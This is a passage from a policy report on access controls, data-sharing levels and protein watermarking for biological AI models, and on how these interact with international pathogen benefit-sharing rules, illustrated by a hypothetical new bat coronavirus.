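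The levels are a non-binding proposal. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference held 50 years after the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different species. Turning the levels into law would take an act of Congress. Until then, Bloomfield and colleagues want funders such as the US National Institutes of Health to adopt initial versions. Existing US policy on research that could be misused applies only to institutions that accept federal grants, which leaves out much of the private sector.

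### Checking who uses the models

Under managed access, a developer keeps a model's weights and lets people use the model only after checking who they are. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, set out a scheme for this in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The more dangerous a tool might be, the more its users would have to prove. NTI also recommends keeping access equitable, with open and consistent criteria for deciding who counts as a legitimate user.

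*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes the main argument for checking people instead of requests. A developer can program a model to refuse certain words or block certain outputs, but nobody can reliably tell from a new sequence what it will do. The paper adapts the rules that make banks verify their customers, and would have research institutions vouch for their scientists. This is sensible where screeners know the institution, but it is likely to work worse for a new university in a poor country or a scientist with no institution.

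Several organisations already restrict access in some way:

- Google DeepMind's public server for AlphaFold 3 refuses to predict certain viral proteins, as the developers of the *Protein Set Transformer* point out.
- Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers its latest systems to design vaccines, and more than 15 partnerships in a year.
- OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, to vetted developers and US government partners, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In October 2026 it added sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.
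- CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared collection of data and AI tools.

No experiment has tested managed access the way one has tested filtering. Supporters argue that vetted users are less likely to do harm and easier to trace afterwards, which is probably true but hard to measure. Developers can also have commercial reasons to keep a model closed. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that some withhold details both to protect commercial value and to limit misuse. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive mattered more.

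The clearest legal duty is in the European Union. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate biological risks. A voluntary code describes how to do this but leaves developers a lot of discretion over their methods. The duty covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so a specialised protein model probably falls outside it. Developers are not specifically required to exclude viral sequences from training data or to vet users, though either measure could help them comply.

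### When the provider is refused

Bloomfield and colleagues do not discuss benefit-sharing, so the conflicts between the two systems have to be worked out from the rules themselves.

A country that supplied a pathogen's sequence could be refused access to a model trained on it. No benefit-sharing rule now in force would prevent this. The Cali rules on non-monetary benefits are loose enough that a developer could offer a training course instead. The data levels give no special right of access to the country or laboratory that supplied a virus, so its scientists would have to apply like everyone else. Refusing access on safety grounds would break no promise in this case, but the country would have much the same complaint as Indonesia had about its flu samples in 2007.

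CEPI's plan is more promising here because CEPI lists data providers among its system's users. They would still have to pass stricter checks for the riskier parts, but a provider that already works with the operator should pass them more easily than a stranger.

Safety exclusions and benefit-sharing rules can together leave a poorer country with neither a useful model of human viruses nor a payment. Open weights benefit poorer countries, but Evo 2 is of little help to a laboratory facing a new human virus because Arc deliberately excluded such viruses from its training data. A developer that excludes these viruses also makes no use of them, so it would probably owe nothing under a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. The country still gets a model for its crops, soil bacteria and livestock, and Arc might not have published the weights at all without the exclusion.

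### When sharing calls for openness

In decision 16/2, governments asked databases to keep access open. Under the graded levels, an archive would have to manage and log access to new viral sequences, which the INSDC archives do not do now. The two demands conflict for those sequences, but the overlap is small because level 1 covers only new entries from one group of viruses.

Scientists and database managers would object to closing this data more than provider countries would. The Africa Group's own design for PABS uses closed repositories, so a developer would have to send its program to the data, much as in a trusted research environment. This design differs from Bloomfield and colleagues' mainly in who runs the computers and why. African governments want to see who uses their sequences and make those users share the benefits, while Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep hazardous data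 away from people who might misuse it.

Closed repositories can create their own safety problem. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a July 2026 commentary, warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do if it was trained on proprietary or state-controlled data. If each region trained models inside its own repository, other governments would know less about those models than about Evo 2, whose training data anyone can inspect. Regional repositories would therefore need to let outside evaluators test the models trained there.

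### Who writes the safety rules

The proposed Pathogen Data Board would be American, and its designers drew on American experience. They want other countries to adopt similar rules, and say the framework can work in the long run only if "all nations with significant biological research labs" do so. That list is reasonable if the aim is to stop dangerous data from spreading, but it leaves out many countries where new viruses emerge and whose scientists find them first. Those countries could have to follow rules on access to their own data that they did not help write.

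The United States belongs to neither the Convention on Biological Diversity nor the WHO, so it has no part in deciding what users of pathogen data owe. But a US board could set the terms of access to GenBank and, if its rules covered companies, to models trained in California. For now, private companies hold most of this power because they choose which trusted partners get access.

The Convention's members took eight years to agree on a voluntary payment, and defenders of quick national rules reasonably argue that a safety rule requiring the same consensus would come after the data had spread. Their case is strongest for the small amount of data at the top two levels, where a few laboratories do the work and delay could be dangerous. It is much weaker for level 1, which covers the ordinary genomes that health services around the world collect and need.

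NTI's call for equity addresses part of the problem. Public criteria would let a laboratory see why it was refused access, and a right of appeal, which Bloomfield and colleagues also want, would let it object. But neither would give provider countries a vote. Giving their scientists seats on the body that sets the levels would cost little and would also help with safety, since a board that only rich countries trust will not persuade other countries to control their data. NTI plans next to define risk tiers for models and to build a platform that demonstrates managed access, so it could include those scientists before the tiers are fixed.

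### Accounts and records that serve both purposes

Biosecurity specialists and supporters of benefit-sharing both need to know who uses the data. A single user account could serve both groups if it recorded the user's identity and employer. A safety reviewer would look at the employer's standing and the project's purpose, while a benefit-sharing fund's staff would only need to know whether the employer is a company in a listed sector. Scientists who oppose registration as a way to collect payment might accept it as a safety measure, particularly if it applied only to new viral data.

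If companies that registered for a safety check also had to make benefit-sharing payments, some might look for the data elsewhere, and safety reviewers would lose track of the users they most want to monitor. Governments could avoid this by keeping the records in one place and letting the safety and benefit-sharing bodies each see only the part they need.

Biosecurity and benefit-sharing proposals also overlap in how they would record a sequence's history. Bloomfield and colleagues want logs of who accessed or changed hazardous data, when and how, with cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering. A provider country could use such a log to find out which companies had obtained its sequence, which no INSDC record shows today. The March PABS draft would add a permanent identifier and the country of origin. Together, the log and the identifier would connect a country to a user, at least until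 the user passed the data on.

Biosecurity controls and benefit-sharing overlap only for pathogens. Level 0, which covers nearly all biological data, requires no log, so the controls would not help with the enzyme from the Malaysian mangrove. They could therefore make PABS easier to run but would help the Cali Fund very little.

### Watermarks in designed proteins

A watermark is a hidden pattern that shows which model produced something. Google DeepMind announced a watermark for proteins on 30 September 2026 in *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026). The method slightly shifts the choice of amino acids while a model generates a sequence, and someone with the key can then look for the pattern.

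A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a secret key marks half of the possible amino acids as favoured at each position of a protein. A natural protein of 300 amino acids would match the key at about 150 positions by chance, give or take 9. If a model chose favoured amino acids more often and its protein matched at 190 positions, fewer than one in 100,000 natural proteins of that length would have at least as many matches by chance. For a protein of 60 amino acids, the same proportion is 38 matches, and about one in 40 natural proteins would have at least that many. Short proteins are therefore much harder to mark reliably in a scheme like this.

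Watermarking changes a protein's sequence, which could make the protein work less well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, describes laboratory tests in which DeepMind designed proteins to attach to three targets, one of them part of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein. Watermarked designs succeeded as often as unmarked ones and attached as firmly. The tests covered only three targets, and attaching to a target is simpler than what an enzyme does, so the results do not yet show that watermarks are harmless in every kind of protein. DeepMind also watermarks predicted structures by changing part of AlphaFold 3's weights, so that anyone who runs the model gets marked output.

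DeepMind built the watermark mainly for companies that make DNA to order. These companies compare each order with known threats, but a protein designed by AI may not resemble any of them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that a company could use a key to confirm that an unfamiliar sequence came from a model with safeguards. A missing watermark does not show whether a sequence is safe or dangerous.

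SynthID Bio could help with two of the harder problems in benefit-sharing, although it was not designed for this. DeepMind suggests using it to flag designed sequences submitted to GenBank or UniProt, so that users can tell them from natural proteins. The biologist Roy Sleator, who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that it could also help trace a design's origin and reduce misleading claims about how a protein was made. An official with the watermark keys could also check the sequence lists in patent applications. A match would be good evidence that the applicant had run a design model, which is an indirect use of sequence data under a broad reading of decision 16/2.

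A watermark would still not show which countries' sequences the model had learned from. It identifies the model, and the sequences could be traced from there only if the developer published its training data. The model's owner may also control the watermark keys. Other experts told Live Science that the same technology can remove the marks, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* adds that altering a protein may change its watermark. A company that wanted to avoid paying could choose a model without one. If governments charged only for marked designs, they would penalise the developers who had taken the most care.

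### One virus, from deposit to restricted model

Suppose a Vietnamese laboratory finds a new coronavirus in bats in December 2026, before it has infected any people, and deposits the genome in GenBank. A Californian company with annual revenue of $80 million downloads it, along with millions of other viral sequences, trains a protein model on them, and sells the model by subscription to vaccine makers. After testing the model, the company's safety staff decide that it is too good at predicting dangerous traits, and the company restricts access to institutions it has vetted.

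Under the rules in force in December 2026, the sequence stays public. Anyone, including people the company would refuse as customers, can download it anonymously from GenBank. Vietnam receives no notice that the company has used it. The company alone decides who may use the model, and no benefit-sharing rule requires it to give access to the laboratory that found the virus. The laboratory may train its own model on the same public data if it can afford the computers.

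The company keeps the subscription income, and its customers keep what they earn from any vaccine. The company's expected contribution to the Cali Fund would be about $80,000 a year on the revenue basis, but no law requires it to pay. The formula in the Yerevan draft would give Vietnam nothing extra for having found the virus.

The outcome changes if the March PABS draft takes effect, the virus is on its list, and the United States adopts the graded data levels.

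| | Rules in force in December 2026 | If the PABS draft and the data levels both applied |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | Open to anyone, anonymously | Managed access in the United States, lifted during a significant outbreak |
| The model | Vetted customers only | The same, though the company might offer free access as its chosen contribution |
| The company's own experiments on the virus | The company decides | Possibly in a US research environment, open only to approved scientists |
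| Money | $80,000 expected by the Cali Fund | An annual payment to the WHO, not yet fixed |
| Vaccines in a pandemic | Whatever Vietnam can buy | Aim of 20% of production for the WHO, with Vietnam one claimant among many |

Vietnam would do better on money and vaccines but might have less access to knowledge. The company's experiments on how the virus behaves could fall into level 3, and Vietnamese scientists would then need approval from an American body to see results about a virus they had discovered. A US rule would also not bind the laboratory in Vietnam, which could make the restriction pointless by putting the same genome in an archive outside the US.

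The PABS draft would let the company choose from a list of contributions, so it would not have to open its model. A direct legal conflict between sharing and safety is therefore unlikely in this case. The company is more likely to pick the cheapest contribution, such as a training course, and cite safety as its reason for not offering the model. Vietnam would have no way to check whether that was the real reason.

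The result also depends on who trained the model. If the foreign group were a university, it would owe the Cali Fund nothing, but under the PABS draft it would be expected to involve scientists from the laboratory that supplied the sequence. Vietnamese virologists would then have a fair chance of working with the model from the start. Negotiators could extend that duty to companies and require any safety restriction to allow access for a vetted laboratory from the supplying country. The laboratory would have to meet the same security standards as any other user, so this would add little risk, and it would give Vietnam a reason to deposit the next sequence.
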